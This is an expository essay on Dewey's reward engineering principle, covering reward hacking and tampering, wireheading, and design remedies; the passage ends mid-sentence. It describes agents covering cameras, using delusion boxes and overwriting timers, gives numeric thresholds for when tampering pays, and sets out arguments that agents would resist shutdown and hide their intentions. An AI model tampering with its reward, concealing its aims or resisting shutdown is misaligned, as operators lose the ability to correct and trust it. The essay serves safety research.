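# Dewey's Reward Engineering Principle: Designing Reward for Agents That Can Control It

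## Reinforcement learning and what Dewey's principle says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical scores. Daniel Dewey, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the reward engineering principle in a 2014 symposium paper. It holds that as such programs become more general and more autonomous, designing their scores becomes more important and more difficult. A program is more general the wider the range of tasks and environments in which it performs well, and more autonomous the more it acts without people checking or correcting it.

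Part of the difficulty is that a sensor, a piece of software or a human judge has to produce the score. A capable program may be able to get a higher score by influencing that source than by doing the work.

### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent gets an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as turning a wheel. It also gets a reward, which is a single number. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it comes to favour whatever led to high reward.

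The quantity to maximise is the expected total over the whole run, and not the next reward alone:

*E*[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ]

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, *r*ₙ is the reward at the last, and *E* is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Because the sum covers many steps, a low reward now can be worth accepting if it leads to higher rewards later.

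Some researchers think this simple scheme is enough to express any aim. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, teach students this idea as the reward hypothesis, which they trace to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of this kind. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and a designer still has to find that reward and a device to compute it. Reward engineering is the work of ensuring that the agent gets reward only when it does what people want. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a researcher describes the hope behind reinforcement learning, which is that if this condition holds, the actions that maximise reward will accomplish what people want.

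### A robot and a camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot throughout to illustrate ways AI systems can go wrong. Suppose a ceiling camera is used to score such a robot, and there are ten messes on the floor. After every minute, a program counts the messes in the camera's picture and sends the robot the negative of that number as its reward, so a clean floor earns 0.

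A robot that clears one mess a minute collects −9, then −8, and so on up to 0, for a total of −45. If it instead pushes two messes a minute under the sofa, it collects −8, −6, −4, −2 and 0, for a total of −20. If it covers the camera lens with tape in the first minute, the program counts no messes and the total is 0, the highest possible score. A learning algorithm that is good at finding high totals will therefore learn to cover the lens.

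Nothing in the example malfunctioned. Amodei and colleagues point out that, to the agent, a flaw in the reward is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is a strategy like any other.

The robot can use the tape because the camera is in the same room. Theory usually leaves out this kind of access. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the mechanism that provides reward is outside the agent's environment, so the agent can raise its reward only by changing what the mechanism measures. This is false for a general-purpose agent acting in the real world, because the computer that stores the reward values is in the environment too. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about board games. Even a game's score has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range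 of actions could interfere with it. They infer that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the thing that implements it. If a person gives the reward, the agent can reach that person and has an incentive to coerce or harm them.

### Hacking and tampering

Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering is reward hacking in which the agent alters the reward source (whatever produces the reward in practice) or the information that reaches it. Putting tape over the lens is tampering. Pushing rubbish under the sofa is hacking without tampering, because the camera and the program work correctly and the fault is in the reward, which counts a floor as clean when no mess is visible. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*,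 call hacking without tampering reward gaming.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a purer case of gaming from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. The remedy is to reword the requirement to be about how clean the floor is rather than how much dirt the robot collects.

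Rewording the definition of a clean floor does much less to stop the robot from taping over its camera. However good the definition is, it still depends on a lens that the robot can cover. This is the practical reason for keeping the two terms apart, although the border between them is not completely sharp. Hiding rubbish under the sofa changes what the camera sees, and so does real cleaning. The distinction seems to depend on whether the reward source still measures what its designers built it to measure.

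Tampering can happen at several points. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes changes to the reward function, the rule that turns information into a number, and changes to the information it receives. An earlier survey, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), lists more points, all of which apply to the office robot. The robot could corrupt the observations (the tape), rewrite the program that counts messes, or overwrite the count stored in memory. If the program had learned what a mess is from ratings given by office staff, the robot could also corrupt those ratings.

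### The 2014 paper

Dewey (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, argued that reward design becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and autonomous. The paper appeared in the 2014 proceedings of *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a spring symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held on the Stanford campus from 24 to 26 March 2014. Mark Waser of the Digital Wisdom Institute chaired the symposium. AAAI lists other, speculative papers alongside Dewey's, including one on how to implement a safe "seed" self and another, "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip", on supposed fallacies in the theory of AI motivation.

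The principle is significant because it contrasts with earlier AI research, which could mostly take the reward as given and work on how to earn it. Games encouraged this approach because they come with a score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that real-world tasks lack a built-in score and that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want. An Oxford doctoral project summary, UKRI's *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divides training an agent into designing the reward and then using it, and places much of the previous research in the second stage.

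The contrast is one of emphasis, since people studied reward design before Dewey. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, from 2010, concerns what it calls the optimal reward problem, in which a designer must find the reward function for the agent that best serves the designer's own goals. It deals with how a well-chosen reward can make up for an agent's limitations, whereas Dewey worries about agents whose abilities outgrow the reward.

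The same difference also appears in current vocabulary. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) uses "reward engineering" for a broad set of techniques for designing reward functions, and the related term "reward shaping" for adding supplementary rewards to make a problem easier to learn. Practitioners usually shape rewards so that the agent wastes less time exploring. Dewey's sense of "reward engineering" is about whether an agent that scores well behaves well. Paul Christiano adopted that sense, and his text on Arbital acknowledges that he borrowed the name from Dewey. The old emphasis has not disappeared. In the 2020s, a researcher working on reinforcement-learning agents titled a talk and a forum post *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

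### Why reward design matters more

Reward design matters more when a bad reward can do more harm, and autonomy increases that harm most directly. If a caretaker works beside the robot, the tape comes off the lens within minutes. If the robot cleans forty buildings at night and the building manager sees only the scores, dirt can pile up for weeks while the record shows perfect floors. Amodei and colleagues write that systems that only output a recommendation to a person have relatively limited potential for harm, whereas people cannot necessarily oversee or correct the damage from systems that directly control something like an industrial process. Dewey, Russell and Max Tegmark make a similar point in the long-term priorities section of the research agenda they wrote shortly after the symposium. They write that some systems meet their formal requirements and still behave badly, and that such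 failures could do more harm as systems become more powerful and autonomous.

Generality matters for a different reason. In their literature review, Everitt and colleagues use Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to what Dewey's principle means by generality. They argue that an agent with more of this ability has more control over whatever affects its goals. If its reward is faulty, a strong agent will therefore succeed at the wrong task where a weak one would fail. A general agent also uses the same reward everywhere it works, so a single design mistake is repeated in every environment.

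### Why it gets harder

The most common reason is that a reward has to cover many situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) says that designers tend to think of some specific training scenarios and make sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. When the agent then meets a new situation, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, the same reward can produce behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a reward based on a count of visible messes may work in one office, but in an architect's studio the count would include drawings spread over the floor, and in a nursery it would include a half-built tower of blocks.

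Patching the reward case by case leaves gaps. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or scrape walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Russell and colleagues consider an extreme case, writing a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that captures an entire body of law. They wrote in 2015 that even a literal version was far beyond current abilities, and would be unsatisfactory anyway, because legislators assume that humans who already share the background values will interpret the text flexibly. Language models have since made a literal version look more achievable, but the objection that it would be unsatisfactory does not depend on the state of the technology.

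A more general agent can also do more things. Amodei and colleagues compare this to software, where the chance of a bug rises steeply with the complexity of the program. Similarly, they argue, the chance that a workable hack exists rises with the complexity of the agent and the strategies open to it. They give no measurements, but they note that an agent could in principle execute arbitrary code from within Super Mario. An agent with enough options could therefore tamper with its score even in a video game, the standard example of a task with a built-in reward.

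Autonomy also makes reward design harder because it removes human correction. Rewards in simple systems often work well only because people repair their faults. If an advertising system falls into an obviously broken feedback loop, its operators can catch the fault in testing or replace the system after losing some revenue, so the original reward only has to be roughly right. Without someone to notice and fix faults, the reward source has to elicit the right behaviour by itself. Hiring more people to watch is not a general solution, because careful evaluation costs too much to apply to every action. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a reward based on how happy a user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. In training, designers would have to settle for something like "is there any visible dirt on the floor?", which the agent could satisfy by hiding dirt under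 the sofa.

The last source of difficulty is that agents may try to manipulate their reward signals or seize direct control of them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expected this to become likely once systems are very capable and general, as an effect like Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target) sets in. They cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for this, though Dewey's own 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value", had also discussed how reward maximisers behave.

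Some early readers of Dewey's principle seem to have taken all of it as a warning about agents seizing control of their reward. Amodei and colleagues cite the 2014 paper once in their discussion of reward hacking, among theoretical work on versions of reinforcement learning that avoid certain types of wireheading. (Wireheading is an older name for an agent taking direct control of its reward, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains.) But a passage earlier in their paper, in the overview of research problems, is much closer to the principle. There they give more complex agents and environments and increasing autonomy as reasons why safety problems will matter more, without citing anyone.

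If the camera were sealed behind armoured glass and the counting program ran on a computer the robot could never reach, the robot could not tamper with its reward. It would still push rubbish under the sofa and clear away the architect's drawings, and at night there would still be nobody to stop it. So someone who thinks that agents will never seize their reward can still accept the principle on the basis of these other difficulties alone.

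The principle is also a claim about a trend. It sets no threshold at which reward design becomes dangerous, and one badly rewarded vacuum cleaner neither confirms nor refutes it. Evidence against it would show that reward design stays as easy, or gets easier, as agents become more general and act with less supervision. This could happen, because designers' tools improve along with the agents. Everitt, Lea and Hutter note that an agent that learns its reward function lets designers hand part of the work to machine learning, and Dewey, Russell and Tegmark allow in their research agenda that more capable systems could make more demanding methods of specifying goals viable. It is therefore safest to read "more difficult" as a statement about the size of the task with the tools held fixed. Whether the tools improve faster than the task grows is an empirical question, complicated by the fact that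 a learned model that judges whether rooms are tidy is one more reward source the robot may be able to reach.

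## Why a capable agent might take over its source of reward

A robot that can reach its camera still needs a reason to cover it. The argument that a capable agent would have such a reason rests on four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions for the reward it expects them to bring.
2. It can learn that a particular process produces the reward.
3. Some of its actions affect that process.
4. It expects those actions to bring more reward than the work its designers intended.

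An agent that meets all four conditions will take over its reward source. The condition about actions is the easiest to accept, as the example of the office robot's camera showed. The other three need more support, and most of the dispute is about whether trained agents choose actions to get reward.

### The first formal versions

The early formal work avoided that dispute by studying agents that maximise reward by definition. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists can use it to study what perfect reward maximisation would involve. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already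 argued informally that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) made this a general objection to reinforcement learning, using AIXI as the model of a reward maximiser. Dewey argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People have other goals, which a very powerful agent of this kind will often work against. Designers can make useful work the agent's best available source of reward, but only until the agent finds a better source. The paper proposed replacing reward maximisers with value learners, which treat experience as evidence about what to value.

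The same year, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out when such an agent would begin to deceive itself. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment, which the agent can program to change its observations before they arrive. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can set it to 1, the maximum, at every step.

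Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has a box and ignores it. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1 per step. Ignoring it is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, if one generously supposes that honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. Comparing the two, the agent will use the box at the latest when

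*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists. At a reward of 0.8, the agent has to be about 83% sure, and at a reward of 1, no degree of confidence is enough.

Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in two agents that do not use reward. One scores itself on whether its observations show that it has reached a goal, so it programs the box to produce those observations. The other scores itself on predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce predictable ones. Only an agent built to maximize its knowledge leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing new about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

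They then put the agent's own code inside the environment, where other things could change it. In a simplified case, the environment either leaves the code intact or replaces it with a "simpleton" program whose reward is always 0. Because the box supplies a constant reward of 1, the agent can lose reward only by being replaced. The best reward maximiser therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. It can also guard itself well, since it has to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else accurately.

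Ring and Orseau call these results "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be as certain about the box as the argument requires. The box takes no effort to use and never fails, whereas a real agent would have to spend time on tampering and might not succeed.

### When tampering pays

The following illustration, with invented numbers, adds those costs. An agent plans over *T* steps. Honest work pays 0.8 a step, for a total of 0.8*T*. Tampering takes 50 unpaid steps and succeeds with probability *p*, after which the agent gets 1 a step. If it fails, the agent gets nothing for the rest of the run. Tampering therefore has the higher expected total when

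*p* × (*T* − 50) > 0.8*T*

At *T* = 1,000, the threshold is 800 / 950, or about 0.84. A weak agent with a 30% chance of success expects 285 from tampering and 800 from working, so it works. A strong agent with a 95% chance expects about 902 from tampering, so it tampers. The reward and the camera are the same in both cases. Designers who tested the weak agent would have seen only honest work and had no warning that the strong one would tamper.

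The threshold depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If the agent loses only the 50 steps and can then go back to work at 0.8 a step, the threshold falls to 200 / (*T* − 50).

| Steps planned (*T*) | Success chance needed if failure ends all reward | Success chance needed if the agent can return to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
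| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

At 250 steps or fewer, even certain success cannot make up for the 50 steps without reward. Over long runs, an agent that nobody punishes for failing needs only a very small chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Autonomy matters partly because people who rarely check on an agent are unlikely to catch its failed attempts.

If honest work already earns the maximum reward of 1 per step and that reward is secure, tampering is never better in this example, because it takes 50 steps and gains nothing. But if there is an even chance that the operators will replace the agent halfway through a run of 1,000 steps, honest work yields only 750 on average. If tampering also prevents the replacement, it yields more than honest work when *p* is above 0.79. The agent is then acting to protect its reward, much as Ring and Orseau's agent protects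 its code.

Giving the maximum reward for honest work also fails to deter tampering if the agent can raise that maximum. If successful tampering yields 10 a step, the break-even chance of success at *T* = 1,000 drops from 0.84 to about 0.08, and it is only about 0.11 even when honest work yields the original maximum of 1. At *T* = 250, where tampering was never worthwhile before, the break-even chance is now 0.10. Ring and Orseau's model defines rewards as lying between 0 and 1, but in a real computer the software sets the limit, and a capable agent might be able to change it.

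### What reward could stand for

All these calculations assume that the agent counts a forged reward as a reward. The robot might instead have learned that reward means a clean floor, in which case taping the lens would gain it nothing. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that experience cannot guarantee that it learns this. They consider an idealised agent that gets information about its goal from its observations, and find that it can never tell the message carrying that information apart from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

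The office robot's past rewards fit two hypotheses, that reward depends on the messes on the floor and that reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory location. Both make the same predictions during ordinary cleaning. The robot could separate them by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera for a minute while ten messes remain. The floor hypothesis predicts a reward of −10, but the robot gets 0. If a caretaker notices and corrects the count by hand, the reward is still the number in memory. Because every reward reaches the robot through that number, no test can contradict the memory hypothesis.

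However, an agent need not act on every hypothesis that it cannot refute. The argument therefore needs further assumptions. Michael Cohen, the lead author, defends six of them in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
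- It has no large built-in bias towards the intended goal and against the goal of controlling the signal.
- It can run an experiment to separate the two goals, and the experiment looks cheap whichever goal is the real one.
- If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

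The last two assumptions mainly concern whether the agent could succeed against people who resist. The first four create the incentive to try, and Cohen's estimates suggest which of those are weakest. He considers very advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid his assumptions, and he deliberately leans towards optimism. He gives a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of such agents. He gives a 30% chance that the assumption that the experiment would lose the agent little reward fails for at least 30% of them, and a 25% chance that the assumption about the absence of bias fails for at least 35%. He gives only a 5% chance that the assumption about winning games fails for even 1%.

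The assumption about bias seems to matter most, because an agent that is confident enough in the floor hypothesis has no reason to try the photograph. Cohen accepts that some agents would have such a bias. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. But an agent that does useful work in the wider world already needs a model containing computers and people, so the theory about the memory cell adds little complexity. The more of the world an agent has to understand for its work, the less reason it has to dismiss the true account of where its reward comes from.

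The other two weak assumptions depend more on how developers build the agent. A one-step experiment takes up a third of the planning horizon of an agent that plans over three steps, but a negligible share for one that plans over thousands. An agent whose training keeps it close to human behaviour may never try the photograph, because the people it imitates would not. Cohen notes that developers already use such training for reasons other than preventing catastrophe, though he expects it to become much less useful once agents outperform people.

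### Whether training produces reward maximisers

AIXI maximises reward because Hutter defined it that way, but a trained neural network's tendencies depend on its training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training will usually not make reward a network's primary interest. He does not expect reinforcement learning to produce "reward optimisers" by default, meaning agents that reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

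He argues that reward makes a network more likely to take certain actions in certain situations, and so strengthens the computations behind those actions. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens those computations. When the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it evaluates the plan of pressing the button with the tendencies it already has, which are about rubbish. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin, so the robot leaves the button alone.

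Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, a robot that pursues full bins scores as well as one that pursues reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that try to maximise it. He also dismisses the theorems that guarantee convergence on reward-maximising behaviour, because they require far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

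Turner accepts the 2011 conclusion for AIXI, which he says would kill its makers and then control its own reward forever, but he doubts that people will train anything like AIXI. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to "model-free" methods, which adjust behaviour directly without giving the agent a separate model for planning. This distinction is not sharp, because a network trained this way can learn to plan internally.

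Two of his qualifications matter for more general agents. In the essay, he allows that training on many tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because reward is common to all the tasks while each specific skill is useful in only a few. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdrew his argument that an agent would acquire other aims before it had any idea of reward. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the beginning. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

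Cohen's reply in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* also depends on how general the agent is. He grants that an agent that plays only chess could earn superhuman reward by trying to win at chess. But he imagines dropping an agent into one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then do it, which he considers deliberate reward maximisation. He sees no reason for an agent with such a strategy to use it only in games.

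This is a good reason to expect general agents to reason about reward, but weaker evidence that they would forge it. An agent could use the score to learn what counts as success and still treat a score it had typed in itself as worthless. In games where the score cannot be edited, that agent would behave identically to a true reward maximiser, so the designers could not tell from training which one they had.

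Cohen and Turner also disagree about what human behaviour shows. Turner thinks most humans learn their values by reinforcement and still avoid taking direct control of their own reward, which suggests that AI agents could too. Cohen answers that humans have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that do not come from past reward. If he is right, human behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent would act if reinforcement were its only source of goals.

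### Planning agents and mixed motives

Turner's restriction to model-free methods leaves out agents designed to plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes doubts that these agents are likely to pursue reward either, though they may seem the likeliest to do so. The agents he describes learn a model of the world and a separate estimate of how desirable each outcome is, then plan to reach desirable outcomes. They cannot consult the true reward function in advance. Training corrects their estimates only when an actual reward differs from the expected one, so they plan with a learned approximation of reward, which may attach desirability to things such as floors, sweets or friends.

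Byrnes gives a reason, which he calls "finders keepers", why the approximation might never shift to reward itself. A child learns that sweets predict a pleasant experience, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same experience. By then the sweets already predict it accurately, so there is no prediction error to correct and the brain signals gain no appeal. Similarly, a robot that already expects reward from clean floors would not come to value a memory location just by finding out what it does. But this protection lasts only while clean floors and reward go together. If the robot ever tries the photograph, it gets more reward than the dirty floor led it to expect, and correcting that error could lead it to favour the photograph.

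He also separates a weak drive for reward, in which an agent prefers more reward if all else is equal, from a strong drive, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak kind to be more common, as it is in people. Suppose the agent in the earlier illustration also values each step with a clean floor at 0.25, in addition to its reward, and gives up cleaning when it tampers. Honest work is then worth 1.05 a step and tampering at most 1, so the agent never tampers, even if it is certain to succeed. But if tampering can raise its reward to 10 a step, tampering is again the better choice at *T* = 1,000 once its chance of success exceeds about 11%.

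Byrnes wrote that a robot "might or might not want to" grab the remote control that delivers its reward. He is less neutral in a later post, *Reward button alignment*, where he writes that connecting the reward function to a physical button will generally, with some caveats, produce an AI that wants people to press the button. He compares the button to an addictive drug.

In his "Maverick Nanny" paper, from the same 2014 symposium as Dewey's principle, Richard Loosemore rejected the assumption that anyone would build a general AI around a single reward. He expected general intelligence to come from designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour, which would leave no single number for an agent to seize. Today's general systems partly support his view, since developers first train them to predict text. But as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out,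 most leading systems also go through reinforcement learning, so reward still affects what they do.

That 2025 paper, led by Yoshua Bengio, makes the most forceful recent case for expecting tampering. It compares an AI agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear has grown and understands its strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. Similarly, an agent that never tampered in training could later realise that every past success involved a high value in one memory location. Bengio and his co-authors call tampering the uniquely correct generalisation from that history, because it explains all the rewards and would allow maximal reward at every step, even when the agent cannot do what people ask. They add that the agent would have to stop people from switching it off, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions until it could prevent that.

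Cohen is one of the co-authors, and the claim that tampering is optimal relies on the 2022 paper, so this is not independent support. The analogy also assumes that the agent wants reward before training, which Turner denies. The bear was already hungry for fish, whereas training would have to create any drive in a network towards numbers in memory. The optimality result identifies which behaviour would earn the most reward, but doesn't establish whether training finds that behaviour.

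The argument may also apply to agents that don't care about the reward number. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats the pursuit of reward as one of several related motivations. Another is a drive to be the version that developers select for deployment, even if that means getting less reward. An agent with that drive would tamper whenever tampering made its selection more likely. An agent's aim can also fall between the number and the task. In the discussion below Turner's follow-up, one reader mentions an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another reader classes the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. An office robot whose aim was a picture with no mess in it would likewise tape over the lens, even if it had no concept of reward.

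## Ways to design reward for an agent that can interfere with it

Dewey's 2011 paper proposed agents with a goal other than maximizing reward, rather than a way to guard the reward. Such agents would have no reason to seize it. Most later designs keep some form of reward but change who produces it or how the agent uses it to judge its plans.

### Agents that do not maximise reward

Let *h* be one complete history of a run, containing every action the agent takes and everything it observes. Let *P*(*h* | *a*) be the probability the agent gives to that history if it takes action *a* next, given what has happened so far. A reward maximiser takes the action with the highest value of

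Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible histories. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser replaces the rewards with *U*, a fixed function that gives every history a score:

Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) × *U*(*h*)

His value learner replaces *U* with an average over candidate functions, each weighted by its probability given the history:

Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) × [*P*(*U*₁ | *h*) × *U*₁(*h*) + *P*(*U*₂ | *h*) × *U*₂(*h*) + …]

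Suppose the office robot considers taping over its camera. Every later reward would then be 0, the highest possible, so a reward maximiser would favour using the tape. But the resulting history also contains the robot's action of applying the tape, and *U* can give a very low score to any history containing that action. The robot also can't gain by planning to replace *U* with a function that gives higher scores, because it scores that plan with its current *U*.

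Writing *U* is then the hard part, because *U* has to give a sensible score to every history the robot might bring about, including those that involve tricks the designer never thought of.

A value learner can act before *U* is fully specified. Suppose papers cover the floor of an architect's studio, and the robot gives equal probability to two candidates for *U*, one that favours a clear floor and one that favours leaving drawings alone. Clearing the papers scores 10 under the first candidate and −20 under the second. Leaving them scores 6 under the first and 10 under the second. The expected score is −5 for clearing and 8 for leaving, so the robot leaves the papers. If it can ask the architect, and the answer will make it 95% sure of one candidate or the other, its expected score rises to 9.15. It therefore has a reason to ask if asking lowers its score by less than 1.15.

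The same example shows a weakness. Hearing "leave them" is worth 9.8 to the robot and hearing "clear them" only 8.5, so if its updating rule counts any voice saying "leave them" as evidence, it does best to play itself a recording of those words. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) worked out when some types of agent have this problem and presented an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Armstrong cites Dewey's 2011 paper for the idea that agents could learn their values.

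A 2020 paper that Armstrong co-wrote, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, calls a learning process uninfluenceable if what the agent learns to value depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the simple case of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The customer's location determines which function is correct, and the drone only has to find out where the customer is. An uninfluenceable studio robot would learn nothing from its own recording, so its expected score would stay at 8 and it would do better to ask. The designer still has to supply a rule that distinguishes the architect from a recording, however well the robot disguises the recording.

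### An evaluator smarter than the agent

Paul Christiano kept the reward but asked who should give it. His Arbital text *Reward engineering* (2016) borrows Dewey's term, links it to the 2014 paper, and uses it for research that replaces a hard-to-optimise goal with an easier one produced by machine learning. For example, a program could learn to predict people's judgements, and its predictions could then stand in for costly human feedback.

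Christiano later posed a more exact "reward engineering problem", again named after Dewey. An agent acts, and an evaluator turns the record of what it did into a reward between 0 and 1. Christiano assumes that the evaluator is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions, and that designers can consult it as often as they like. He asks how to compute the reward so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too. He compares three methods:

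- **Direct supervision.** The evaluator scores what the agent did. This can fail even with a smarter evaluator, because the agent knows how it arrived at its action. If it has to draw an original picture, it can copy one existing picture with small changes, and the evaluator might have to check every picture in existence to find out.
- **Imitation.** The agent earns reward for behaving like the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator stacks blocks quickly and its tower falls 1% of the time, while the clumsier agent's tower always falls at that speed. The agent should stack slowly, but the evaluator never does, so there is nothing to copy.
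- **Inferring a reward from behaviour.** A program works out what the evaluator seems to be maximising, and the agent trains on that. An evaluator that always builds perfect towers gives no clue about whether a short tower is better than an unstable one. If the inferred reward is a function that scores records of behaviour, it is also a direct supervisor, with the same blind spots.

For direct supervision, Christiano mainly suggests showing the evaluator how the agent chose its action, perhaps by training the agent to explain itself. He notes that this creates a conflict, because a helpful explanation will sometimes lower the agent's score.

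This is much narrower than Dewey's question. Dewey worried about agents whose abilities outgrow the reward, which Christiano's assumption rules out. The assumption also doesn't address whether the agent can reach the computer that records the evaluator's verdict.

The argument for direct supervision fails when the evaluator is weaker than the agent. If the evaluator is better informed, the agent's best guess about the verdict is also its best guess about what is good. But an agent that knows more than the evaluator can predict where the verdict will be wrong and get more reward by exploiting those mistakes. Explanations also help less, because the evaluator may not be able to follow or check them. One response is to strengthen the evaluator, for example by letting a person consult many copies of the current agent before judging its successor. This restores Christiano's assumption only if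 the person and the copies together remain stronger than each new agent.

### Protecting the reward source

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) takes a more practical approach and lists ten preliminary ideas for countering reward hacking. Several apply directly to the robot and its camera.

| Remedy | Effect on the office robot | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap the reward | Rules out enormous rewards from a rare trick | Covering the lens still earns the ordinary maximum |
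| Combine several rewards | The robot has to fool two cameras and a dust sensor | One action may fool all of them |
| Train the reward function in advance and freeze it | The robot cannot corrupt the staff ratings it was trained on | Nobody can teach it anything new afterwards |
| Isolate the counting program | The robot has fewer ways to reach it | Engineers will not find every bug |
| Hide how the reward arises | The robot cannot plan around a process it knows nothing about | A general agent may need that knowledge for its work |
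| Set trip wires | A deliberate, monitored weakness reveals tampering | A capable robot may recognise the trap and tamper elsewhere |

The remarks about dust sensors and general agents extend their list, but most of the trade-offs are theirs. They also suggest making the reward function an agent that looks for cases where the robot expects a high reward but a human would give a low one. They add that this agent would have to be more powerful than the robot, which is close to Christiano's assumption.

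Another of their ideas, model lookahead, is to score the agent's plans. If the agent plans to replace its reward function, the current function can give that plan a low score. The penalty has to come at the planning stage because the current function can't penalize the agent once it has been replaced.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues turned this idea into a detailed theory in their 2019 paper on reward tampering, which they revised in 2021. They did not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against more capable agents, so they looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper. They drew causal diagrams and checked whether any path led from the agent's actions, through the reward program, to the quantity the agent maximises. The agent has no incentive to alter the program if there is no such path, and may or may not have one if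 there is.

Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at step *t*, and Θₜ the reward program installed at that step. A standard agent choosing at step *k* maximises the sum over later steps of

*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

so each future state gets its score from whatever program is running by then. In what Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function), the agent instead maximises the sum of

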